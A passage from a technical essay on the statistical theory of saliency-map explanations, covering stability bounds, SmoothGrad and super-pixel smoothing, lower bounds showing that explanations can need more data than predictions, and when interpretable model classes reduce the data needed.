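simple gradient: G = 2PR·(D₁ + … + D_{L−1})

SmoothGrad: G = D_L·R/σ

The simple gradient's bound contains a sum over layers for the same reason as the capacity bound, and Stein's lemma again removes this sum for SmoothGrad. For integrated gradients, M, G and the bound are all 2R times as large as for the simple gradient. The maximum length of a map is also 2R times as large, so the ratio of the bound to that length is the same for both methods.

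These results assume activations whose slope never exceeds 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1, which excludes ReLU. SmoothGrad can partly avoid this restriction because its G doesn't depend on how fast the slopes change. Only the training loss still has to be smooth, and Ye and Farnia smooth it by using a version of gradient descent that averages the loss over Gaussian noise in the weights.

### An example with βc = 1

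When βc = 1, the two terms are equal at the best t₀, and the bound becomes

stability error ≤ 2√(2cKGTM)/(n − 1)

The earlier network, with three layers of norm 2, has P = 8, D₁ = 1, D₂ = 4 and D₃ = 12. For 32 × 32 colour images of length 28, Ye and Farnia's general limits give K = D₃R = 336 and β = 10K², or about 1.1 million. With 50,000 images and 100 passes through them, T is 5 million. The bound for the simple gradient is then 0.41, compared with a largest possible distance of 16 between two maps.

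Suppose we collect four times as many images. If T stays at 5 million, the bound falls by a factor of four, to 0.10, but each image gets only 25 passes instead of 100. If we keep the 100 passes, T also grows fourfold, so √T doubles and the bound only halves, to 0.21. Reducing the bound to 0.1 with 100 passes takes about 850,000 images.

The bound applies to replacing a single training image. Turning one training sample into an entirely separate one takes 50,000 replacements. At 0.41 per replacement, the bound on the total change in the map is about 20,000, far above the maximum of 16. More data doesn't help, because the number of replacements grows as fast as the bound on each one shrinks. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the difference between maps from networks trained on two halves of a dataset. Ye and Farnia's experiments nevertheless measure this difference, because retraining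 after single replacements would take too much computation.

A more serious problem is that βc = 1 requires c to be about one millionth. All 5 million steps together can then move the weights by at most 0.005, while three matrices of spectral norm 2 have a combined length of more than 3. Training would therefore leave the network almost exactly at its random initialisation. The true β may be much smaller than this worst-case limit, which would allow larger steps. But if we keep the limit and set c = 0.1, βc is about 113,000. The bound is then far above 16, and doubling σ changes it by less than 0.001%.

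### Step sizes and momentum

Step sizes that shrink like 1/t are uncommon in practice, but *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains why the proofs require them. For a non-convex loss, the distance between two runs can grow like exp(β × the sum of the step sizes). With step sizes of c/t, the sum grows like c·ln(T), so the exponential becomes a power of T. With constant step sizes, the growth stays exponential in T. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs losses for which two runs with constant step sizes diverge exponentially, so a better proof would require extra assumptions about the loss or the data.

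One such assumption, made by Ma and colleagues, is that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the network's output by a power of that constant. Only the direction of the weights then affects the predicted label, and for some of these networks the steps may shrink as slowly as 1/√t. Their result is about prediction loss. Extending it to saliency maps would probably require rescaling the maps first, because the length of a gradient map depends on the size of the weights.

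Ye and Farnia trained their ImageNet networks with a step size that stayed constant for 30 passes at a time, and with momentum, which adds a fraction of the earlier steps to each new one. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) prove that momentum worsens the stability bound by at most a constant factor, of the order of 30 for the common momentum setting of 0.9. But they assume a convex loss, and none of these theorems covers the ResNets that Ye and Farnia tested.

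### What smoothing gains and costs

The noise level σ enters the SmoothGrad bound only through G, which is proportional to 1/σ. In Ye and Farnia's theorem, the bound scales as 1/σ to the power 1/(βc + 1), although they describe the improvement in their introduction as a factor of 1/σ. Doubling σ therefore divides the bound by √2 when βc = 1, and by only 1.19 when βc = 3. The full factor of 1/σ holds for convex losses, where the bound is 2KG/n times the sum of the step sizes, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

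They also describe SmoothGrad's bound as the simple gradient's bound multiplied by a constant smaller than 1, which is true only if there is enough noise. In the example, the SmoothGrad bound is 0.41·√(0.15/σ), so smoothing lowers the bound only when σ exceeds 0.15, or 15% of the pixel range. At σ = 0.3 the bound is 0.29. Below 0.15, the simple gradient's bound of 0.41 still applies to SmoothGrad, since averaging gradients can't make them more sensitive to the weights.

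For the cost of smoothing, Ye and Farnia prove that

smoothing error ≤ P·(s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_{L−1})·σ√d

where d is the number of input values. The first two factors limit how fast the gradient can change as the input moves, and σ√d limits the average length of the noise. Doubling σ doubles this bound. Ye and Farnia call the result a trade-off: more noise makes the maps more stable but less faithful to the network.

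Ye and Farnia prove only that one upper bound falls as σ grows while another, on the smoothing error, rises. The second bound is vacuous in the example, where it is about 400 at σ = 0.15 although two maps can't be more than 16 apart. The true smoothing error can't keep doubling either, because the smoothed map shrinks towards zero as σ grows and the error levels off at the length of the unsmoothed map, which is at most 8. Their experiments are better evidence for a trade-off, because the measured smoothing error rose with σ while the maps of separately trained networks moved closer together.

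How much smoothing changes a map also depends heavily on the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) treat SmoothGrad as a filter that removes fine detail, and measure the average spatial frequency of maps before and after smoothing. (They call the change an "explanation gap", a different use of the term.) SmoothGrad lowered the frequency by 27% for a convolutional network with ReLU, by about 6% for a ResNet50, and by less than 1% for a vision transformer. Training the convolutional network with a smoother activation roughly halved the frequency of its unsmoothed maps, a larger drop than SmoothGrad produced. This suggests a way around part of the trade-off, since the new network's unsmoothed map has no smoothing error.

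### Averaging over super-pixels

*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages saliency scores over neighbouring pixels instead of noisy copies. A standard algorithm first divides the image into *super-pixels*, small regions of similar colour and texture. Each pixel then receives the mean score of its region. The regions depend only on the image, so they are the same for any two networks.

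The reference is again the map of f*, or the average of the maps if there are several best networks. The maps are computed for the predicted probability of a class instead of its raw score, because adding the same amount to every score changes the raw scores but not the probabilities.

Averaging within regions never increases the distance between two maps. Suppose two maps differ by 3, −1, 1 and 1 on the four pixels of a region. The squared distance is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. After averaging, the maps differ by 1 on every pixel, and the squared distance is 4. Gong and colleagues prove that the reduction in squared distance is always the number of pixels in the region times the variance of the differences within it, which here is 4 × 2 = 8.

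The gain from averaging therefore depends on how the noise is correlated across pixels. If the differences between two maps are independent from pixel to pixel and average to zero, averaging over a region of 50 pixels cuts the maps' expected squared distance by a factor of 50. If all 50 pixels differ by the same amount, averaging does not reduce the distance. Gong and colleagues expect the noise to be nearly independent because the algorithms that draw the regions do not use the labels.

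Their main theorem is the counterpart of Ye and Farnia's first. If replacing one training example moves the map by at most ε on average, the expected explanation gap is at most ε. Averaging never increases distances, so the super-pixel map satisfies the same condition with the same ε or a smaller one. The theorem does not give a rate in n, so it cannot be used to calculate how many training images are needed.

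Gong and colleagues prove that averaging makes the guarantee no worse. They also conclude that it can't increase the explanation gap itself, but this doesn't follow, because the gap is a difference between two errors and averaging may reduce one more than the other. If the simple gradient has an error of 5 on both training images and new images, its gap is 0. If averaging reduces these errors to 2 and 3, respectively, the gap rises to 1, even though both errors have fallen.

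The method loses all detail within a region. If the network relies on a single pixel in a region of 50, the map gives every pixel in the region one fiftieth of that pixel's score. Scores of opposite sign also cancel. A network that detects fine stripes may have slopes of +1 and −1 on alternate pixels, which average to zero over the region even though the prediction depends on those pixels. Larger regions make both problems worse. In Gong and colleagues' ImageNet tests, 1,000 to 2,000 regions per image worked well, or about 25 to 50 pixels per region for a 224 × 224 image, while very large regions reduced both stability and fidelity.

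### Stable maps with no information

The main objection to using stability as a goal is that a map can be stable because it does not depend on the network. A method that returns the same grey square for every network and every image has a stability error of zero. SmoothGrad approaches this case as σ grows, because its maps shrink towards zero. The grey square would fail the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, which test whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Ye and Farnia accept that stability is separate from these checks, and leave the effect of σ on them for future work.

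They reply that an engineer debugging one network should smooth very little, while a researcher looking for a pattern in the world should accept more smoothing in return for stability. Gong and colleagues draw the same distinction. It is a reasonable guide to choosing σ or the size of the regions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since a grey square is useless to both and a second measure is still needed to rule it out.

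The smoothing error rules out the grey square, but it isn't quite the right measure for the researcher. Suppose that each network's map consists of a pattern common to all the networks plus its own ripple, and that the ripples average to zero across networks. A filter that removed exactly the ripples would have a smoothing error as large as the ripples. This loss matters to the engineer, because the ripple is part of how that network behaves, but it doesn't matter to the researcher. A better measure for the researcher would be the distance between the average smoothed map and the average unsmoothed map, which is zero for this filter and large for the grey square. Ye and Farnia compute something close to this in an appendix on bias and variance, but they compute the bias separately for each network, so removing the ripples still counts as a loss.

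## Whether explanations must need more data than predictions

All the bounds so far are upper bounds, and Choi and Farnia infer that maps need more data than predictions by comparing one upper bound with another. This doesn't follow, because the size of an upper bound depends on the proof as well as on the task. Suppose we want to estimate the probability that a coin lands heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of a toss, shows that 2,000 tosses are enough. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 are enough for the same task, so the difference comes entirely from the proof.

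To show that maps need more data than predictions, we need a *lower bound* for maps that is larger than an upper bound for predictions. A lower bound is a number of examples below which every method fails. Krishnamurthy's (2017) course notes on learning theory, *Lecture 21*, introduce lower bounds for a similar reason, because we can't know from upper bounds alone whether a method is the best possible.

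Lower bounds that apply to every method concern the worst case over a family of distributions, because a method that always returns the same map needs no data if that map happens to be correct. A common way to prove such a bound is to find two distributions in the family whose samples look almost alike but whose correct explanations differ. Any method that is usually right about one of them will often be wrong about the other. In what follows, the correct explanation is that of the best classifier, f*.

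### Two Gaussian classes

Consider a problem with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs x with 101 features. The classes have means μ and −μ, where μ is an unknown vector of length 1. Each feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The best classifier computes μ·x and predicts its sign. The gradient of this score is μ at every input, so μ is the correct explanation. Only the direction of μ matters, because doubling all the weights changes no prediction.

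The natural estimate of μ is w, the average of yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples. Each yᵢxᵢ is μ plus noise, so w is μ plus noise with standard deviation 1/√n in every direction. Noise along μ itself only makes w longer or shorter. The noise in the other 100 directions has a total length of about √(100/n), and it tilts w away from μ by an angle θ with

tan θ ≈ √(100/n) = 10/√n

With 1,000 examples, tan θ is 0.316 and θ is about 17.5°. The tangent of 5° is 0.0875, so reducing the angle to 5° takes (10/0.0875)², or about 13,000 examples.

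For the error rate, consider an input from class +1. Its score w·x has mean |w|·cos θ and standard deviation |w|, and the classifier makes a mistake when the score is negative. So

error rate = Φ(−cos θ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The best possible error rate is Φ(−1) = 15.9%. At 17.5° the cosine is 0.954, and the error rate is 17.0%.

| Training examples | Typical angle from μ | Error rate |
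|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45° | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 17.5° | 17.0% |
| 13,000 | 5° | 16.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.8° | 15.9% |

An angle of 17.5° matters to someone who wants to rank the features. With 1,000 examples, each weight has a standard error of 0.032, while a typical weight is about 0.1. If two features have true weights of 0.10 and 0.08, the learned weights put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. With 13,000 examples, this happens about 5% of the time.

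A small angle barely raises the error rate, which is flat near its minimum. For small angles θ (in radians), the excess over the best error rate is about 0.12·θ². Since the angle is 10/√n, the excess is about 12/n. Halving the excess error therefore takes twice as many examples, while halving the angle takes four times as many. The same pattern appears in most models that have a smooth risk and a single best setting of the weights.

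In this example, we can also show that no other method does better. Suppose μ is equally likely to point in any direction. After n examples, the probability density of a candidate direction u is proportional to exp(n·w·u), which peaks where u points along w and decreases equally on all sides. So no estimate has a smaller expected angle to μ than w does. A similar calculation shows that no classifier, linear or not, has a lower expected error rate than the sign of w·x. Since w does equally well whichever way μ points, no method can do better than w for every μ.

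More general results give the same rate for predictions. Li, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *Minimax Gaussian Classification & Clustering*, prove that the best possible excess error for two such classes shrinks like 1/n. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, allow correlated noise and prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds of order d/n for d features. Their proof uses the estimated mean's error, which is of order √(d/n).

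The gap between the data needed for explanation and for prediction is real, but its size depends on how accurate each must be. Getting the explanation to within an angle of 5° takes 13,000 examples. Getting the error rate within 1 percentage point of the best takes only about 1,200, but getting it within 0.1 points takes about 12,000. We can't say in general which angle is as strict as which error rate, but if we keep tightening both tolerances in proportion, the explanation eventually needs more data, by a factor that grows without limit.

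Explanations don't always need more data than predictions, because prior knowledge can remove the separation. Suppose we know that only one of the 101 features carries any signal. The explanation is then the name of that feature, and about 30 examples identify it with a probability above 99%. Identifying it also gives the best possible classifier. A classifier that uses any other feature is right half the time, so the prediction needs the same data as the explanation.

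### Slopes of an unknown function

In the Gaussian example the best classifier is linear. Suppose instead that we know only that the probability of a class varies smoothly with the input. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found how fast any method can learn such a function or its derivatives from noisy observations. The smallest achievable error is of the order of n^(−r), with

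r = (p − m)/(2p + d)

Here p is the number of derivatives the function has, d is the number of inputs, and m is 0 for the function itself and 1 for its slope. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had proved the same rate for the error at a single point. That proof covers labels of 0 or 1, so it applies to class probabilities.

With p = 2 and one input, r is 2/5 for the function and 1/5 for the slope. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 316 samples (10^(5/2)) for the function and 100,000 (10⁵) for the slope.

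To prove that no method can do better, Stone adds a small bump to the function and asks whether it could be detected from the sample. If the bump has width h, smoothness limits its height to about h^p. About n·h^d examples fall on it, and their noise makes it undetectable as long as n·h^d·h^(2p) is no larger than about 1. The widest undetectable bump therefore has h = n^(−1/(2p+d)). This bump changes the function by h^p but the slope by h^p/h = h^(p−1), which is much larger.

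With 100,000 examples, p = 2 and one input, the hidden bump is about 0.1 wide and 0.01 high, and roughly 10,000 examples fall on it. If the labels are close to coin tosses, the average of those 10,000 labels has a standard deviation of 0.005, which is too large to detect a bump of this height reliably. So no method can reliably estimate the function to much better than 0.01, or its slope to much better than 0.1. The bump is a milder version of the ripple that made two networks agree on labels but not on maps. Smoothness rules out the ripple, because its slope changes far too fast, but allows the bump.

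The separation depends heavily on p. With one input and p = 2, the slope needs the square of the number of samples that the function needs. At p = 10, the function needs about 126 samples and the slope about 215, so the slope needs little extra data when the function is very smooth.

Yang and colleagues could conclude that learning slopes takes hardly more data than learning values because their learner is given the target's slopes directly. Stone's learner is given only noisy values, which is much closer to the position of someone training a classifier on labels. *Minimax optimality for sequential gradient-free minimization of smooth functions and their derivatives* (2026) gives the same exponent as Stone, with an added logarithm, for finding where a derivative is smallest.

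I doubt that the rates give useful numbers for images. With p = 2 and the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph, learning even the function itself to within 0.1 would take about 10^1538 samples. Networks learn to classify such photographs from 50,000 examples, so the functions they need to learn must have a lot of structure besides smoothness. That structure might help with learning slopes as much as values, or more. The rates don't rule this out, because a lower bound for a large family of functions need not hold for a smaller family inside it.

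*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of training examples a neural network needs, but for accurate predictions rather than explanations. Let W₀ be the number of hidden units a two-layer network needs to classify a distribution perfectly. If the trained network is wide enough, on the order of W₀² examples are enough for it to generalise well. For some distributions, a network that minimises the empirical risk on fewer than the order of W₀ examples generalises poorly. If W₀ is 1,000, and ignoring all other factors, the number of examples needed is between a thousand and a million.

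The lower end partly carries over to gradient maps. Integrating a score's gradient along a path recovers the score up to a constant, so a network whose gradients are close to those of f* everywhere must also have nearly the right scores, up to a constant. A sample too small for good predictions is therefore usually too small for good gradients. But this only shows that gradients need at least as much data as predictions. Proving that they need more would require a lower bound for gradients above W₀².

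### When no amount of data is enough

The bump argument uses two candidate functions whose samples are hard to tell apart. Sometimes two classifiers with different explanations fit every possible sample equally well, and the lower bound on the amount of data needed is then infinite.

The simplest case is the softmax ambiguity, which gives the hypothesis class many best networks with different maps. In the general form that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, adding any function g(x) to the score of every class changes each score's gradient by ∇g(x) but leaves every probability unchanged.

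*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that networks with the same predictions can have different explanations. Its example is an altered version of VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, that gives the same probabilities as the original. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's pre-softmax scores highlight the upper left corner of the image, whichever class they are meant to explain. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities don't change, so this ambiguity is easy to avoid.

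A harder problem arises when the data don't vary in every direction. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4·income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any decision. Adding 1,000 times this quantity changes the weights on gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender now seems hardly to matter, although the bank discriminates exactly as before. No sample of applicants, however large, can distinguish the two sets of weights.

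Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data that lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions inside a space of D inputs. For any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all the data but has a gradient close to the target. If the entries of the maps lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most k/D. For images with 3,072 pixel values that vary in only 30 independent ways, this bound is about 0.01. The difference can be this small because the outputs on the data determine the gradient only along the surface, and most directions lead off it.

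What ends up in those other directions depends on the training procedure. When we train the bank's classifier by gradient descent on the logistic loss, each step changes the weights by a multiple of some applicants' features. All of these are perpendicular to the direction (0, 0.4, −1), so the weights never move along it. If training starts from random weights, two runs keep different random values in that direction however many applicants they see. If both runs start from zero, they keep the value zero and the explanations agree, but the agreement has nothing to do with applicants or loans. (A penalty on large weights would also push the value towards zero.)

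Real data rarely satisfy such an equation exactly. Photographs, for example, contain sensor noise, which adds a little variation in every direction. In logistic regression, the standard error of a weight is inversely proportional to the spread of the data in that weight's direction. If the spread is a hundredth as large, estimating the weight as precisely takes 10,000 times as many examples. So even when the labels determine the gradient in principle, estimating it may take far too many examples to be practical.

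Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the map that lies along the data surface. This removes the directions that the labels don't determine, but estimating the surface also takes data, though not labels.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, studied a related weakness in trained networks. For 100 images classified by VGG-16, they found tiny changes that turned each image's saliency map into that of a different image while leaving the network's output almost constant. The classifications stayed the same, and the outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. They trace the effect to the sharp curvature of the network's output, and smoothing the network's activations before computing the map largely undid it. The experiments show that in real networks, nearly equal outputs barely limit how much two gradients can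 differ. They don't show that labels leave the gradient undetermined, because they concern a single network under attack.

Although score gradients can be arbitrary, those of real networks often resemble the object in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because ordinary training happens to make the scores track how common each kind of image is within a class. When they trained networks to track this more closely, the gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and weakening the match had the opposite effect. If they are right, a map of raw score gradients may be stable across training samples and still describe the images better than it describes the decision.

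### The argument from robustness

There is also an indirect argument that explanations need more data. A classifier is *robust* if small deliberate changes to an input don't change its prediction. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Networks trained to be robust also tend to have clearer saliency maps, so one might conclude that clear maps need more data.

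The theorem proves that robust classification can need more data than ordinary classification. It again uses two Gaussian classes, but with d features and means of length √d, so each of the many features carries a weak signal. With noise of up to the order of d^(1/4), a single training example is enough for an error rate of 1%. If an adversary can change every feature by up to ε, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough to train a robust classifier. With fewer than the order of ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has a robust error rate close to 50%.

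We can work out the angle θ between the learned weights and the mean vector in Schmidt and colleagues' model, though they don't discuss explanations. With 10,000 features whose means are +1 or −1, and noise of standard deviation 6 in each, the mean vector has length 100 and the noise in one example has length 600. So tan θ = 6, and the weights learned from one example are about 80° off. The error rate is still only 0.3%, because thousands of weak signals add up. If an adversary may change each feature by 0.25, the error rate rises to 72%.

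Five training examples bring the robust error rate down to about 0.6%, but the learned direction is still 70° off. Getting within 5° takes (6/0.0875)², or about 4,700 examples. In this case, accurate predictions need one example, robust predictions need five, and a good explanation needs thousands. This is much stronger evidence for a separation than the argument from robustness. It also undermines that argument, because the classifier becomes robust long before its explanation becomes accurate.

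Schmidt and colleagues' other model is a clearer example of the same point. Each feature is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ. The classifier can round every feature to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust predictions too. Linear classifiers, which can't round, still need many more. With 10,000 features and τ = 0.1, the error rate after one example is about 0.002%, but 40% of the learned weights have the wrong sign. The simple gradient is even less useful, because rounding makes it zero at almost every input.

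Robust classification of real images also seems to need more training data than ordinary classification. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. It classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones. Its accuracy on attacked training images was roughly 50 points higher than on attacked test images. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

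Later work qualifies even this part of the argument. Dan and colleagues show that when they measure the signal that remains after the attack, the excess robust error shrinks like d/n, as the ordinary excess error does. They also cite three 2019 papers showing that the extra examples don't need labels.

Robust training also changes which classifier is best, and therefore which explanation is correct. Suppose, as in a simulation by Dan and colleagues, that there are 50 features with unit noise, the first with a mean of 0.6 and the rest with a mean of 0.1, and that an adversary can change each feature by 0.1. The best ordinary classifier uses all 50 features in proportion to their means. The adversary can cancel the signal in 49 of them, so the best robust classifier uses only the first. The two classifiers' weight vectors are 49° apart. The robust classifier has a much cleaner map because it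 depends on fewer features, not because the ordinary classifier's map has been estimated more accurately.

Something similar seems to happen in image classifiers. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the maps of robust networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects. They then replaced the textures in the photographs but kept the shapes. A robust network that was 66% accurate on ordinary test images classified 20% of the altered ones correctly. An ordinary network, deliberately undertrained to about the same accuracy on ordinary images, classified only 10% of the altered ones correctly. So robust networks depend more on shape, and their maps look different at least partly for that reason.

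Clearer maps aren't better in every respect either. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and robust networks on three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, robust training raised the sparsity of gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is the sparsest, and made the maps less sensitive to noise in the image. But accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 91% to 81%, and on all three sets the maps changed more relative to changes in the network's output. Sparsity and resistance to noise are also properties of a single network's maps, which can have both and still differ from the maps of a second network trained on different images.

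## Results on which interpretability lowers the need for data

The results so far concern how much data a learner needs to recover the explanation of the best network when it can pick any network from a large class. Other researchers study classifiers that people can read directly, or learners that receive explanations along with their labels. In both settings, interpretability can reduce the number of labelled examples needed to learn an accurate classifier, rather than to recover an explanation.

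### Interpretability as a restriction

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, leave interpretability undefined. They assume only that someone can judge whether each classifier in a class H is interpretable, and ask what happens when the learner must choose from the *interpretable subclass*, H_I. This subclass might contain the decision trees below a certain depth, or the networks whose saliency maps look sensible to a panel of annotators. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training sample. The analysis therefore doesn't apply if an engineer trains fifty networks and keeps the one whose maps look best on the training images. Judging the maps on held-out images avoids the problem.

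The risk of the learned classifier is the approximation error of its class plus the estimation error. Restricting the class H can't lower the approximation error or raise the bound on the estimation error. With far more examples than the capacity of H requires, the estimation error is small for both classes, so the restriction barely reduces it and may still increase the approximation error. With fewer examples, the reduction in estimation error may equal or exceed the increase in approximation error. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to explain why some papers report a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and others don't.

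Suppose that H contains a million classifiers, the best with an error rate of 10%, and that a thousand of them are interpretable, the best of these with an error rate of 12%. By the finite-class bound, with 95% confidence, the classifier that empirical risk minimisation picks has an error rate of at most the best in its class plus 2ε(n), where

ε(n) = √((ln|H| + ln 40)/(2n))

with |H_I| in place of |H| for the subclass. So 2ε(n) is 5.92/√n for the full class and 4.60/√n for the interpretable one. The difference, 1.31/√n, equals the 2 points of extra approximation error when n is about 4,300.

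| Training examples | Guarantee, all 10⁶ classifiers | Guarantee, 10³ interpretable ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.7% | 26.6% |
| 4,300 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 20,000 | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 | 11.9% | 13.5% |

The interpretable subclass has the better guarantee below about 4,300 examples, and the full class does above that. This crossover depends strongly on how much the restriction reduces accuracy. If the best interpretable classifier were 1 point less accurate than the best overall, the crossover would be at about 17,000 examples, and if it were 4 points less accurate, at about 1,100.

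These figures come from comparing two upper bounds, so they don't show how many examples the full class actually needs before it produces better classifiers. If the true estimation errors were a third of the bounds for both classes, it would need about 480.

In *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 18 features from 568 patients to predict five-year survival with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells. The network correctly predicted the outcome for 84 of 122 test patients, and a logistic regression on just age and one blood enzyme did so for 85. When they added penalties that pulled the network towards the two-feature model or a standard staging system, the best result was 88. Differences of a few patients could easily be chance, but the network without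 penalties had no visible advantage over the two-feature model.

The restriction can also be a bad choice at every sample size. If H contains a classifier that makes no mistakes, the sharper version of the finite-class bound applies, and the error rate is at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For a million classifiers this is 16.8/n, or 1.7% with 1,000 examples. If the best interpretable classifier has an error rate of 2%, the subclass can't reach 1.7% with any amount of data. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that moving to the interpretable subclass can replace a fast 1/n rate with a slow 1/√n rate, which may outweigh the benefit of the smaller class.

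Their last example concerns computing time and uses rules of the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each Aᵢ is a list of conditions on yes-or-no features that must all hold. With 20 features there are at most 3⁶⁰ such rules, and if one of them is always right, about 1,400 examples suffice at ε = δ = 0.05. But no efficient algorithm can reliably learn a rule of this form, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

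The learner can get round this by rewriting the rule, since any such rule is equivalent to a long list of triples, "u or v or w", all of which must hold, where u, v and w are conditions from A₁, A₂ and A₃. The learner can easily find a list that fits the sample by starting with every possible triple and deleting those that fail on some positive example. There are 11,480 different triples for 20 features, so the same bound rises to about 160,000 examples. The result may also be too long for anyone to read. In this case, requiring a readable rule greatly reduces the data needed but makes the search intractable.

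### How often simple classifiers are accurate

If the interpretable subclass contains a classifier as good as the best in H, the crossover never occurs. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simpler class contains a classifier nearly as good as the best in H. The argument relies on the *Rashomon set*, the set of models in a class that perform about equally well on a dataset. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

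To see why a large ratio helps, suppose that 1% of a class belongs to the Rashomon set and that a thousand simple classifiers are spread through the class as if at random. The probability that at least one of them is in the set is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If the ratio is one in a million instead, that probability is only 0.1%. The assumption that simple classifiers are spread randomly may not hold. Linear functions of raw pixels, for example, are concentrated in a small region of the functions that an image network can compute, and the accurate networks may all lie outside it.

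In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why the Rashomon ratio is often large for tabular data in fields such as criminal justice, lending and healthcare. They conclude that noisier datasets lead to larger ratios because of the way analysts usually train models.

Label noise also moves the crossover in the earlier example, from about 4,300 examples to about 12,000 if 20% of the labels flip at random. A classifier then counts as wrong when it errs on an example with an unflipped label or is right about one with a flipped label, so error rates of 10% and 12% become 26% and 27.2%. The crossover moves because the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

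Measuring the Rashomon ratio directly is hard. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports the rule of thumb that if several very different learning algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. This is a correlation, so a simple, accurate model may still not exist, but looking for one takes little effort.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, treat the approximation error on its own. They start with a fixed classifier and a class of simple yes-or-no tests, and ask how deep a decision tree built from those tests has to be to imitate the classifier. If the class of tests has a finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities:

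- For some distributions of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close, but no limit on their depth holds for all distributions, even as a function of the accuracy.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

If the tree depth required grows at any predictable rate as the accuracy increases, it doesn't have to grow at all. Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a classifier that separates the inside of a disk from the outside. Tests that compare only the horizontal coordinate with a threshold can't describe a disk. Tests for which side of an arbitrary straight line a point lies on can, but the tree has to get deeper as the data get closer to the edge. If no data fall in a thin ring around the disk, a polygon drawn within the ring separates the classes perfectly. A ring with a width of 10% of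 the radius needs a polygon with 8 sides, and one with a width of 0.1% needs 71. A tree that checks the sides one by one has a depth equal to the number of sides, so a tree of fixed depth can still be too deep to read.

Bressan and colleagues don't address how much data it takes to find the tree, but part of the answer follows from their theorem. Trees of a fixed depth, built from tests with a finite VC dimension, also have a finite VC dimension. So in the third case, some finite number of examples is enough to find a good tree whatever the distribution. The theorem doesn't give this number because it doesn't give the depth.

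### Bounds for particular designs

#### Networks that select a few features

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, build a network called SparXnet that adds up K curves, each of which depends on one input feature:

F(x) = β + Σₖ θₖ fₖ(Σᵤ Wₖᵤ xᵤ)

Here u runs over all d features. For each k, the weights Wₖᵤ are positive and add up to 1, and training pushes one of them towards 1 and the others towards 0. Each curve fₖ is a small neural network that takes a single number as input, so a doctor could plot it and see, for instance, that the predicted risk of heart disease jumps at a certain blood pressure.

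Up to logarithmic factors, Ledent and Liu's bound on the number of examples is proportional to K·L²/ε², where L limits the steepness of the curves and ε is the accepted excess risk. The bound depends only logarithmically on the total number of features d, and it doesn't depend on the number of weights inside the curves. This is possible because limiting the steepness of functions of one variable is enough to limit their capacity. For functions of D variables, the logarithm of the covering number at precision ε grows like (L/ε)^D. If L/ε = 10, (L/ε)^D is 10 for one variable and ten billion for ten variables.

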